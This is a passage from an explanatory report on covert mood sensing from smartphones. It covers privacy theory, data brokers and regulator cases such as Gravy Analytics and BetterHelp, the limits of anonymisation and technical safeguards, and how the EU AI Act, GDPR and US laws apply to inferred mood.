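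Mood is private largely because people choose whom to tell. Someone might tell a sister about a bad month but not a manager. Covert sensing takes that choice away, and a company can keep the resulting estimate for years after the mood has passed.

A wrong estimate can do similar harm, because people who believe it may act on it. Correcting it may also require the phone's owner to reveal more private information. For example, they might have to tell an employer about a miscarriage or the end of a marriage to show that a quiet week at home was not a sign of depression.

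Radway and colleagues showed people inferences drawn from their own phones, and some of those who disliked a wrong inference worried about its consequences. One participant, whose income the software had overestimated, did not want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake. Others didn't mind flattering errors, such as an inference that they had a more prestigious job, but a false estimate of low mood is unlikely to flatter anyone.

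About 12% of the errors were true of someone other than the participant. For example, the software inferred from photographs that one participant owned or often rode a horse, but the person in the pictures was the participant's daughter. A mood model could make a similar mistake if a child borrowed a parent's phone at night and the software treated the screen use as a sign of insomnia in the parent.

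### Control or context

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what makes such uses wrong. On one account, privacy is control over information. The legal scholar Alan Westin defined it in 1967 as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum instead defines privacy as contextual integrity, which means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people gave it. She describes each movement by the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes.

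Suppose a patient with insomnia lets a sleep clinic's app estimate their sleep from screen use and movement. The clinic passes the nightly totals to the patient's employer, which uses them to decide whom to promote. This is wrong on both accounts if nobody asked the patient, but the accounts lead to different conclusions when the details change.

| What happens | Control | Context |
|---|---|---|
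| The clinic sends the data to the employer without asking | Wrong, because the patient did not agree | Wrong, because information given for treatment now serves to judge a worker |
| The patient had ticked a box allowing the clinic to share data with "partners" | Acceptable, if ticking the box was a real choice | Still wrong |
| The clinic shows the data to a doctor covering for a colleague, without asking | Wrong on a strict reading | Acceptable, because patients expect it |
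| The patient shows a sleep chart to a colleague to explain a bad week | Acceptable | Acceptable, but not if the colleague passes it to the manager |

A defender of the control account can reply that the box did not offer a real choice, because the patient did not know who the "partners" were. This is a good reply, but it implies that valid consent is rare, since few people can follow where their data goes.

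The employer might also use the sleep data to estimate the patient's mood. The control account is hard to apply here, because the patient never had the estimate and so could not share or withhold it. The context account gives a clearer answer, because a manager has learned something about an employee's mental state from a clinic, and people do not expect clinics to inform managers.

A weakness of the context account is that it depends on settled expectations. People know roughly what a doctor may do with their records, but they have no settled expectations of a free app that is part mood diary and part advertising business. Expectations can also get worse. If many employers began monitoring sleep, the practice might come to seem normal without becoming fairer. Context is the better test of who may receive a mood estimate, but consent is still needed where nobody knows what to expect.

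### From the app to the buyer

Radway and colleagues divide the trade in personal data into sources (such as apps), intermediaries (such as data brokers) and buyers. The buyers they cite include advertisers and organisations that use the data to decide who is eligible for public benefits.

Developers often include other companies' code in their apps. A software development kit, or SDK, is a ready-made package of code that does a job such as showing advertisements or counting users. It runs inside the app and can use the permissions the phone's owner gave the app. If the owner lets a weather app read the phone's location, an SDK inside that app can usually read it too.

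Sherman (2025), in *These Pregnancy Apps May Be Sources for a Location Data Broker*, sets out several ways for location data to reach a broker:

- The developer puts the broker's SDK in the app and lets it collect the data.
- The developer collects the data and sends it from its own servers to the broker's.
- The company behind an SDK sells the data without telling the developer.
- The app sends data to an online auction for advertising space, and a bidder copies it.

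Inspecting the phone does not reveal a transfer between two companies' servers. In the last two cases, even an honest developer may not know about the sale, so its app store declaration may be wrong. Two of the pregnancy apps that Sherman examined did not mention location on their Google Play pages, although both appeared in a list of a broker's apparent sources.

The auctions use real-time bidding, in which companies compete to place an advertisement while the app is loading it. Bidders receive information about the phone to help them decide what to offer. According to 404 Media, brokers can monitor this process and collect phones' locations, and many location firms now do this instead of paying developers to include their code in apps.

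Some data brokers sell mental-health information. The Washington Post's *Now for sale* reports that when Joanne Kim, a researcher at Duke University, asked brokers what they would sell her, 11 companies were willing to supply bundles that included mental-health information, such as which antidepressants people took. SC Magazine reports that one broker charged $275 for 5,000 aggregated counts of mental-health records, while others wanted $75,000 or $100,000 a year for access. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy says the brokers' checks on their customers seemed minimal.

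Kim's work shows that there is a market for lists of people with depression or anxiety, but not that any of the entries came from phone sensors. Prescriptions, purchases and questionnaires are simpler and probably better sources.

### Gravy Analytics

Phone users never see much of the trade in their location data. In December 2024 the US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced a case against Gravy Analytics, a location data broker in Virginia, and its subsidiary Venntel. The FTC said the companies claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from around a billion phones and other mobile devices. It alleged that the data could identify people and that Gravy kept using it after learning that they had not given informed consent.

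Gravy also sold inferences about people. It drew virtual boundaries around places to list people who had attended events related to medical conditions or visited places of worship, and other lists linked individuals to further sensitive characteristics. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Data Brokers for Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2024), from an American privacy organisation, adds that some of Gravy's suppliers confirmed consent only vaguely or not at all, and that Venntel relied entirely on Gravy to check consent.

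The FTC's published account does not mention mood estimates. Gravy's figures work out at an average of about 17 signals per device per day, or one every 85 minutes. Zhu and colleagues' study of mood in St. Louis planned to record location every three minutes, or 480 times a day. Seventeen signals a day might still show whether someone had stayed at home all week, which is most of what the entropy example needed, but they would miss short trips. Some phones presumably sent far more signals than others.

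The settlement bars both companies from selling or using data about sensitive places such as medical facilities, except in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement. The FTC (2025) finalized the order in January. Data had already leaked by then, and TechRadar's *Privacy of millions worldwide compromised as huge data location broker got hacked* dates the first report of a breach to 7 January 2025.

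The hackers posted samples of the data and demanded a ransom. Sherman writes that the samples included signals from phones in the White House, the Kremlin and Vatican City, along with a list that seemed to name the apps the data came from. The dating app Tinder denied any relationship with Gravy, and the religious app Muslim Pro said it had not authorised its advertising networks to collect location data. Both companies could be telling the truth if the data leaked from advertising auctions.

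### Mental-health apps

Users of mental-health apps have lost control of their information even when they gave it for treatment. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts, and promised to keep the answers private. In 2023 the FTC accused it of passing questionnaire information, email addresses and IP addresses to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. BetterHelp also used the email addresses of people who had been in therapy to target Facebook advertisements at similar people. The FTC later finalized an order requiring the company to pay $7.8 million and stop sharing health data for advertising.

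This case is wrong on both accounts of privacy, because BetterHelp's customers had not agreed to the sharing and information meant for a counsellor ended up with advertisers. Facebook's search for similar people is closer to mood inference, because it used what Facebook knew about some users to pick out others who had told BetterHelp nothing.

Cerebral, which offers mental-health treatment online, sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies including LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok, according to a complaint the FTC announced in 2024. Tracking tools on its website and in its apps passed on names, prescriptions and medical histories. Cerebral also sent more than 6,000 patients promotional cards without envelopes, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnosis to anyone who saw them. It agreed to pay more than $7 million over the data sharing and its cancellation practices.

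Similar accusations continued in July 2026, when the FTC, California and Utah sued Hims & Hers, an online health company that sells treatments for anxiety, depression and other conditions. Their *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses the company of misleading customers by promising a "100% online, private, and secure" process. According to the FTC, the company gave lists of certain customers to advertising platforms such as Meta and Snap, and tracking technology automatically reported what visitors did on its website.

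Richards (2026), in *Have you used the Opal screen time app?*, describes a lawsuit filed in November over Opal, an app that helps people use their phones less. Opal asks new users about their habits and what triggers them. The plaintiff, Christian Mosquera, alleges that an SDK in the app sent these answers to Amplitude, an analytics company, along with details of each user's device and sessions. Opal told users in its privacy policy that private data stayed on the device. The claims in both 2026 cases are allegations, not findings.

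Data sharing extends beyond mental health apps. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports a settlement over a period-tracking app that shared health data with Google.

Most of the information in these cases came from what people typed, bought or clicked. None of the companies is accused of estimating mood from motion or location. But the SDKs and server connections that carried questionnaire answers could carry a mood score just as easily.

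### Advertisers

The best-documented dispute about targeting people by mood concerns Facebook. In 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a 23-page internal document prepared for a major Australian bank. According to VICE, the document allegedly described how Facebook could tell when young people felt "worthless" or otherwise bad about themselves.

In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, Facebook called the article misleading and said that the company "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, using anonymous and aggregated data, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had bypassed its review process. Facebook therefore accepted that the analysis existed and that an advertiser had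 received it, and disputed only its purpose.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, alleges in written answers to the US Senate that the company systematically identified when teenagers were emotionally fragile and sold advertisers access to them (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025). She says the practice was widespread throughout her time there.

Senator Grassley (2025), who chaired the Judiciary Committee, quoted internal messages about the 2017 article in a letter to the company's chief executive. In the messages, the company's head of public policy asked whether it was unable to rule out that it targeted people by insecurity or feelings. A senior privacy officer answered, "That's correct, unfortunately." Grassley concluded that the public denial appeared misleading. He also repeated an allegation by Wynn-Williams that advertisers could target a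 girl with beauty products after she deleted a selfie.

The messages are good evidence that staff doubted they could issue a full denial, but weaker evidence that advertisers could buy access to sad teenagers. Facebook's advertising menus might have had no such option, while its software learned, without any label for sadness, that certain advertisements did well after certain behaviour. This is conjecture, but it would fit both the denial and the messages.

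Wynn-Williams also cites a Facebook patent application on determining personality characteristics, including emotional stability, from people's activity on a social network. Emotional stability is a lasting trait, so estimating it would not reveal someone's mood at a particular time. A patent application also shows only that a company wanted rights to an idea. LSE Business Review's *Tech firms want to detect your emotions and expressions* (2017) links to a news report of another Facebook application, about watching users through their webcams. The article also describes eyeQ Go, a device that measured shoppers' facial reactions to goods on a shelf.

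Phone makers are now restricting the identifiers that advertisers use to follow people between apps. Radway and colleagues expect this to increase the value of inferences from data that users share themselves. An advertiser that can no longer see which other apps a person uses has more reason to draw inferences from their photographs and calendar.

### Employers, schools and insurers

Employers have already used software that judges people's expressions. HireVue, an American recruitment software company, analysed job applicants' faces in video interviews, but announced in January 2021 that it had stopped. The applicants knew they were on camera, which distinguishes their case from one in which an employer covertly estimates its staff's moods from their phones. None of the cases above involves an employer doing that.

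Such an employer could install an app on work phones, get data from a wellbeing programme or try to buy lists from a broker that does not ask why it wants them. The harm would be hard to detect, because someone who is passed over for promotion rarely learns the reason.

In 2018, Chinese media reported that a high school in Hangzhou was using classroom cameras to classify pupils' expressions, including sadness and anger. The idea of schools covertly estimating mood from pupils' own phones remains conjecture, but a school could say that it was doing so for pupils' welfare. Even if that were the motive, monitoring pupils' messages would do harm, because a pupil may talk frankly to a friend by message only when no teacher is reading.

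Insurers have a financial interest in health data. The American life insurer John Hancock announced in 2018 that all its policies would include a programme that rewards customers for healthy behaviour, which they can record with a fitness tracker. Customers know about this programme and choose whether to share their activity. An insurer that set prices from covert mood estimates would deny customers that knowledge and choice, but this use is conjecture.

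The estimate would not have to be accurate to be worth money. Take the earlier example of a depression test that is right 75% of the time, used on 1,000 people of whom 100 are depressed. Suppose, for illustration, that each depressed customer costs the insurer an extra $2,000 a year. The 300 people with an alarm include 75 who are depressed, so their average extra cost is

75 × $2,000 / 300 = $500

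The 700 people without an alarm include 25 who are depressed, so their average cost is about $71 a year. An insurer that charged each group its average cost would break even. The 225 people wrongly flagged would each pay about $430 a year more than the people without an alarm, for an illness they do not have. Whether an insurer may do this depends on the law.

### Police and abusive partners

Sherman writes that the data broker Gravy sold location data to law enforcement through Venntel, and the FTC objected that the companies had collected data for commercial and government uses without verifiable consent. When police buy data that a broker already holds, the person it describes may never know.

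Police use of mood estimates is conjecture. Police might want to find people at risk of suicide, or people they thought likely to become violent. Most of the alarms would be false, as in the earlier example of suicide risk.

An abusive partner can get data without a broker by installing stalkerware, software that secretly tracks someone's location or messages through their phone. In 2021 the FTC banned the company behind one such product, SpyFone, from the surveillance business. These products track facts such as where someone is, and there is no comparable public record of abusive partners using mood estimates.

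A partner who knew the phone's passcode could open a mood app and see that the phone's owner had felt better on the days they spent apart. An alert meant to bring in a supportive relative could also reach the person causing the distress. Someone who said they were happy while the app displayed "low" might have to justify the difference, and could be in more danger if the app's estimate was accurate than if it was wrong.

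### Why removing names fails

Companies and researchers often say they protect people by removing names from their data. This works badly for location data, because a person's movements identify them almost as well as a name does.

A few records of where someone was, and when, can be enough to single them out. In a city of a million people divided into 500 areas, with 2,000 people in each at any time, knowing that someone was in one area at 8 a.m. on Monday leaves 2,000 candidates. If people moved around at random, knowing the person's area at a second time would leave about 2,000 / 500 = 4, and knowing it at a third time would usually leave only one. In practice, neighbours often work in the same district, so it takes a few more observations to tell them apart.

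Mohr and colleagues' figure, that four points of place and time single out 95% of people, comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, who used 15 months of mobile phone records. The records gave each person's location only by the nearest phone mast and the time only to the hour. Two random points were enough to single out more than half of the people. Making the places and times less exact made people harder to single out, but only gradually.

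To name the owner of a location trace they have singled out, an attacker still needs a few known points from another source, such as a home address, a workplace and a dated holiday photograph. Colleagues and former partners often know that much. If a mood study published location traces with names removed, a colleague who recognised one trace could read weeks of that person's mood ratings.

Sherman considers it virtually impossible to anonymize location data for individual devices and keep it useful to buyers. Brokers' records typically include an advertising identifier, a code that stays with the phone, so all of the phone's locations can be linked without a name.

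Of the 42 studies that Shen and colleagues reviewed, 36 did not mention anonymisation. Those studies may still have removed names, so the count is a better measure of what studies report than of what they do. But 13 of the 42 made their data openly accessible, and anyone deciding whether to join such a study would need to know how the team had protected the data.

### What technical safeguards leave exposed

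Engineers can reduce how much data leaves a phone. *FacePsy* (Islam and Bae, 2024) describes a system for detecting depression that starts when the owner does something such as open a chosen app. It processes photographs on the phone within about ten seconds and then deletes them. The app also notifies people while it is collecting data and when it restarts after a crash.

FacePsy keeps its photographs on the phone, so a thief who broke into the research server would find no pictures of bedrooms or half-dressed participants, which were among the fears of MoodCapture participants. But the phone does send the server measurements of the face, including muscle movements, smiles, the angle of the head and the positions of 133 landmarks. These measurements describe a particular person's face, and the team used them to estimate depression. Islam and Bae's claim that personal data does not leave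 the device is therefore true of the images but not of the measurements.

Protecting the images does not prevent software from using them to estimate depression. In a four-week study of 25 people, FacePsy's model had an AUC of 0.67 for people whose data it had not been trained on, and 0.81 when its training included data from the same people on other days. Protecting the images might satisfy a participant who objected to photographs, but it would not help one who objected to software estimating their depression.

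**Sending features instead of raw data** also does not stop the recipient from inferring mood. A phone could calculate location entropy itself and upload one number a week, so the recipient could not use the data to work out which church or clinic the owner visits. That is a real gain, but researchers choose these features because they are linked to mood, so the number can still be used to infer it.

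A phone could also keep the mood estimate on the device. The estimate could still be exposed to whoever is holding the phone, or by what the app does with it. For example, if the app requests an advertisement for people who feel low, the request reveals the estimate. Owners also have to trust that the data stays on the phone. Opal promised that it would, according to the lawsuit against it, but an ordinary user could not have checked.

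**Federated learning** can also work phone by phone, with each phone sending only its adjustments to the shared model. The adjustments can still give the data away. Take the invented model from the worked example, g(1.5 − 4H), where H is location entropy. For one labelled week, a standard training method adjusts the two numbers in proportion to

estimate − label, and (estimate − label) × H

Suppose the owner spent the week at home, so that H was 0.20, and reported low mood, which counts as a label of 1. The estimate was 0.67, so the phone sends the difference between the estimate and the label, −0.33, and that difference multiplied by H, −0.066. The server divides the second number by the first and gets 0.20, the owner's entropy. It can also tell that the owner reported low mood, because the estimate always lies between 0 and 1 and only a label of 1 makes the difference negative.

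Combining adjustments from many weeks and many phones before anyone sees them largely prevents this. The size of the groups also matters. Keeping data separate by country, as Kalpande and colleagues did, protects students from foreign institutions but not from the one that holds their own country's data. After training, the model can still estimate the mood of anyone whose phone runs it.

**Added noise** means changing data at random so that no single record is reliable. Suppose each phone reports its owner's mood as "low" or "not low", and tells the truth three times out of four. If 100 of 1,000 people feel low, the company receives about 75 true reports of low mood and 225 false ones, 300 in all. It knows how the noise works, so it can calculate the real number:

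(300 − 250) / 0.5 = 100

The 250 is the number of "low" reports the company would receive if nobody felt low, and each person who does feel low adds 0.5 on average. The company learns the total but little about any individual, since three out of four "low" reports are false. This would suit a project like Yahoo Japan's national mood score, but not an app that advises one person, because the noise would make the advice unreliable.

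Adding noise also protects people less when a phone reports every day. Someone who feels low for ten days in a row will produce seven or eight "low" reports, while someone who never does will produce two or three. Location noise averages out in the same way. If an app shifts each night's reading by a random error of about 500 metres in each direction, the average of 100 nights will be only about 50 metres out, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. A phone can avoid this by choosing one random shift and keeping it, but then anyone who knows one of the user's addresses can work out the shift.

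Deleting data limits how long all of these risks last, because a company cannot lose deleted data in a breach or sell it after a change of owner. Radway's system, for example, deleted the raw data as soon as it had produced its inferences, and deleted the inferences from the server once the phone had downloaded them.

Deleting data after hackers have copied it protects people much less, because no order can make the hackers delete their copy. The FTC ordered Gravy to delete its historic location data and any products made from it, though Gravy may keep data that it has made non-identifying or non-sensitive, or that people agreed to let it use. Gravy must also tell customers who received the data in the previous three years about this requirement.

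## What the law covers

The FTC acted against Gravy Analytics partly because the company's data covered sensitive places such as clinics. Much privacy law likewise applies only if the data, or a company's conduct, fits a category that legislators have chosen. For mood sensing, the most important categories are biometric data, health data and misleading claims. Whether a rule covers a mood estimate can depend on which sensor it came from and who holds it.

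### Emotion recognition under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2024, has specific rules for software that infers feelings. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The definition depends on purpose, not accuracy, so MoodCam would count if a company sold it in the EU, even though its AUC for valence was only 0.64. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

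The definition does not specify which data are biometric. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data about a person's face, body or behaviour are biometric only if they allow or confirm the person's unique identification. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), the AI Act drops this condition, so its definition of biometric data includes behavioural biometrics, meaning distinctive features of people's movements, gestures and motor skills. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they are the best available guide to which phone signals count as biometric data.

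| Phone signal | Biometric under the AI Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Yes | The guidelines name facial expressions |
| Voice | Yes | The guidelines name the voice |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | The guidelines name keystrokes |
| Words typed | No | The guidelines exclude analysis of what a text says |
| Way of walking, from the motion sensor | Yes | The guidelines name gait |
| Number of steps | Unclear | A total keeps little of how a person walks |
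| Location | Probably not | Coordinates describe where a person went, not how they moved |
| App use and screen unlocks | Probably not | The guidelines do not mention them |

TapSense discarded the letters people typed and kept the rhythm, so a commercial version would legally count as an emotion recognition system. Software that reads a teenager's messages for signs of despair would not, although most people would probably find it more intrusive.

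Whether location data count as biometric has to be judged by analogy. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, do not treat police software as biometric when it follows a suspect through the places where they validated a transport ticket. This example concerns identifying people rather than inferring emotions, but the Act uses the same definition of biometric data for both. The Commission also lists "movements" alongside facial expressions and body postures as a biometric source of emotion, which could suggest that location data are covered. In that list, however, the word most naturally means movements of the body, not travel between places.

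App use is a less clear case. The 2026 draft adds "click patterns" to the examples of behavioural biometrics. A record of how someone taps would probably qualify, but a log entry for opening a news app at 02:14 probably would not.

### Moods, emotions and illnesses

The Act refers to emotions, not moods, but the Commission wants "emotions" read broadly. Under the draft, for example, a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood from voice and heart rate is an emotion recognition system, even if only the wearer sees the results.

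The rules on emotion recognition do not cover detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue, or identifying whether a person is sick. A model that labels a person "sad" from their typing is therefore covered, but the same model might not be if its output were relabelled "tired". The Commission warns against avoiding the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude", and would presumably also object to calling it "fatigue".

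Depression is both a feeling and an illness. The Commission treats systems that detect burnout or depression in workplaces and schools as banned, so it evidently does not accept that a product falls outside emotion recognition because it detects depression. Elsewhere, a developer who claimed to detect only an illness would gain little, because the product could still fall under biometric categorisation, the Act's category for systems that use biometric data to sort people into groups. The draft classes emotion recognition as high-risk, and does the same for a system that sorts patients by stage of disease based on how they walk.

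### The ban at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, dates the ban to 2 February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

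The wording of the ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission interprets it as covering only emotions inferred from such data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. A court could interpret the ban more broadly, to include moods inferred from location or messages.

"Workplace" includes home offices and cars, and the ban also protects job applicants, trainees and volunteers. HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces and the classroom cameras reported in Hangzhou would both be illegal in the EU today. A call centre may not use webcams to track its employees' anger, but it may use voice analysis to track its customers' anger. A language-learning app that infers emotions is legal unless a school requires its pupils to use it. An employer is not excused because the seller's terms forbade such use, since the ban applies to the employer as well.

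The exceptions are narrow. The therapeutic exception covers medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of stress or wellbeing does not qualify, so a school that used pupils' typing to look for depression would break the law. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer could monitor stress in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals if the stress posed a specific danger, but could not use the results to judge their performance. The Commission also allows systems that help autistic employees or students.

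The Act's preamble bases the ban on the unequal power between the parties and on doubts about the science. It describes emotion recognition as unreliable and poor at generalising, which fits the eight-country study, where models did no better than chance on new people in other countries. Models that use location have the same weaknesses, so neither reason justifies treating them differently from models that use faces.

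This ban does not cover advertising. A shop may infer customers' emotions from their typing or voice messages to choose which advertisements to show them, although the Act separately bans some harmful manipulation and some exploitation of vulnerable people.

### The duty to tell people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required organisations that use emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. In its guidelines on this duty, the European Commission (2026) explains that everyone exposed, including children, must receive the information no later than their first exposure. One example is a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

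The duty also applies if the software analyses recordings later. Someone who let an app take photographs for another purpose is entitled to know when the company starts to infer emotions from those photographs. A partner in the background probably has the same right if the software also analyses their face, but a pop-up on the owner's phone does not reach them.

Of the four questions about covert sensing, the duty mainly covers inference. The AI Act requires an organisation to tell people that emotion recognition is operating, but not why. A user could therefore receive a correct notice without learning that an insurer buys the results, although data protection law would require more. The organisation also does not have to tell people each time. The right form of notice may depend on how long and how often people are exposed, but the Commission sets no interval for reminders, so a person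 could see a single pop-up before months of sensing.

Informing people does not make the system legal. The duty to inform has an exception for some police work, and people who use a system for purely personal purposes are exempt. The European Commission does not count crime as purely personal, so an abusive partner could not rely on that exemption where secret tracking is a crime. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

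### High-risk rules and their delay

An emotion recognition system that the ban does not cover normally counts as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and state how accurate the system is, among other duties. Many published mood studies would not meet the accuracy requirement, because they leave out sensitivity and specificity.

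Some providers of listed systems can avoid these duties, for instance if the software performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the European Commission's draft, this exemption does not apply to profiling, which includes automatic evaluation of a person's health or behaviour. Software that estimates one person's mood would almost certainly count as profiling.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, which can include medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August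 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

In December 2026, a company can offer Europeans an app that estimates mood from their faces without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the people exposed to it are informed and the app is not for workplaces or schools. The company must still obey data protection law.

### Research systems

The AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A European version of MoodCapture would therefore be exempt from the ban, the high-risk rules and the duty to inform. Because universities are educational institutions, they would need this exemption to run a study like StudentLife that estimated their own students' moods from voice recordings.

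The exemption applies only while the system is used purely for scientific research. If a university passed the same estimates to its counselling service, it would be using emotion recognition on its students, and the ban would apply unless the medical exception did. The separate exemption for work before a product launch does not cover a company's tests of a nearly finished product in ordinary life. The European Commission says such tests need participants' free and informed consent or must follow other special arrangements.

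The Commission accepts that researchers may use the exemption to study deceptive techniques that would be illegal in a product, but adds that they must follow ethical standards and other EU law, including data protection law. The AI Act therefore leaves covert research almost entirely to ethics boards and the GDPR.

### Is an inferred mood health data?

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers any data about an identifiable person. It generally forbids using "special categories" of data, including health data, unless one of a list of exceptions applies. Health data include information about a person's mental health that reveals something about their health status.

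An estimate that a named person is depressed easily fits the GDPR's definition of health data. An estimate that they were irritable on Tuesday afternoon is less clear, because everyone is irritable sometimes and the GDPR has no category for emotions. The more an estimate resembles a symptom, such as two weeks of low mood with poor sleep, the stronger the case for treating it as health data.

Nobody has to state a fact openly for the law to protect it. The EU's Court of Justice has decided three cases that bear on inference:

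- In a Lithuanian case in 2022, an anti-corruption law required officials to publish the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that this was sensitive data, because readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from it.
- In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court held that data on visits to certain websites and apps can be sensitive. It does not matter whether the information revealed is correct, or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
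- In 2024, the Court held that orders for medicines from a German online pharmacy were health data even if the products needed no prescription and the buyer might have been ordering for someone else.

Under the Meta ruling, a label of "depressed" is still health data even if the model is often wrong, so a seller of weak mood estimates could not use their inaccuracy to argue otherwise.

None of these cases involved an estimate from phone sensors. The deductions were simple enough for any reader to make from a partner's name or a list of medicines. Inferring low mood from a year of location coordinates requires a trained model, and even then the estimate is rough.

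On a wide reading of the law, coordinates are health data whenever somebody could infer a health condition from them. Almost everything on a phone would then be health data, and even a map app would need one of the exceptions before it could give directions. On a narrower reading, coordinates become health data only when their holder sets out to estimate a condition, or when they show something obvious such as weekly visits to a psychiatric clinic. Ordinary apps could then carry on as before. The Court's statement that a company's aim does not matter favours the wide reading. The narrower reading is more practical and would still cover covert mood sensing, because whoever does it runs a model to estimate the user's condition.

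### Consent and research under the GDPR

One way to use health data legally is to get the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose. The usual conditions for informed consent apply, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Letting an app use location data is not explicit consent to having it estimate depression. Companies often justify using ordinary data by their "legitimate interests", but this is not enough for health data.

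Anyone who collects personal data directly from people must also tell them the purpose at the time. European data protection authorities treat observation by a device, such as a camera or a Wi-Fi tracker, as direct collection, so this rule should also apply to a mood app. The invented study described to participants as being "about how people type" could not meet the requirement to state its purpose if that purpose was to estimate mood.

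Under the GDPR, researchers who get data from somebody else may withhold the information they would normally have to give people if providing it would seriously impair the research, as long as they protect people's interests in other ways. So a team that bought location records from a broker might have more freedom not to inform people than a team that installed its own app, although the people in the broker's records have had less chance to object.

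Researchers may also reuse data that someone collected for another purpose, and the preamble accepts consent to broad areas of research when they cannot yet specify every use. National or EU law may allow research on health data without explicit consent. In return, researchers must apply safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, and collect only the data they need. National laws differ, so the same study might need explicit consent in one member state but not in another.

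The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself such a decision if lenders relied on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold mood scores to insurers or employers, even if their staff made the final decision.

A separate EU directive on electronic privacy requires consent before anyone reads information stored on a person's phone, unless that is necessary for a service the person has asked for. This could cover the motion sensors that apps can read without a prompt, though live sensor readings do not clearly count as stored information.

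### HIPAA and the FTC

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Its best-known health privacy rules, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), apply to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data on their behalf. HIPAA protects a mood score in a hospital's records but usually not one in an app that someone downloaded for themselves, because the developer is not working for a hospital or an insurer.

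This leaves most consumer apps to the FTC, which can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Deception is the simpler charge. BetterHelp promised privacy and then shared its customers' data, so the FTC could compare the promise with the practice. A company that estimates mood covertly may have promised nothing, but the FTC can still argue that it left out something important or that the practice is unfair. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that wider benefits do not outweigh. People cannot avoid sensing they do not know about, but a substantial injury is hard to prove when nobody knows what the companies that bought the estimates did with them.

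The FTC also requires health apps outside HIPAA to notify users of a breach, including when an app shares their data without permission. When it revised this rule in 2024, the FTC explained that health information can include facts inferred from other data, such as location and purchases. But the rule protects records that an app keeps mainly for the individual, such as a mood diary, so it probably does not cover a hidden mood score that exists only for advertisers.

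US federal law bars health insurers from charging more because of a person's health on policies sold to individuals and small businesses, so the earlier example of pricing by depression alarms would be illegal in those markets. Life insurers have more freedom. The EU's AI Act lists AI systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, whichever sensor the data came from.

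### Washington, Illinois and California

Washington State law goes further than federal law. The state's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health. It expressly includes health information derived from other data ("proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data"), including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs them for a product the person asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation to sell them. People can sue a company that breaks the law.

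This law comes closer than most American laws to requiring consent for the inference itself. The company behind the weather app, for example, would have to ask again before estimating mood from location. The law does not cover people in their role as employees, government bodies, or research that follows the federal rules on human participants.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 protects fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a private company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing, state the specific purpose and how long it will keep the data, and get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

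The Illinois law excludes photographs but covers scans of "face geometry". The 133 facial landmarks that FacePsy sent to its server plausibly count as such a scan, while a probability that someone is smiling is much less likely to. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the law does not cover facial data that cannot identify anyone, so a mood app that kept only very coarse measurements might fall outside it. The law does not cover typing rhythm, motion or location. Where it applies, the notice must state the purpose, which the AI Act's duty to inform does not require.

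California's general privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone, including their psychological trends. Residents can ask larger companies for a copy of this information, which could reveal a hidden mood score if they think to ask the right company.

### The app stores' rules

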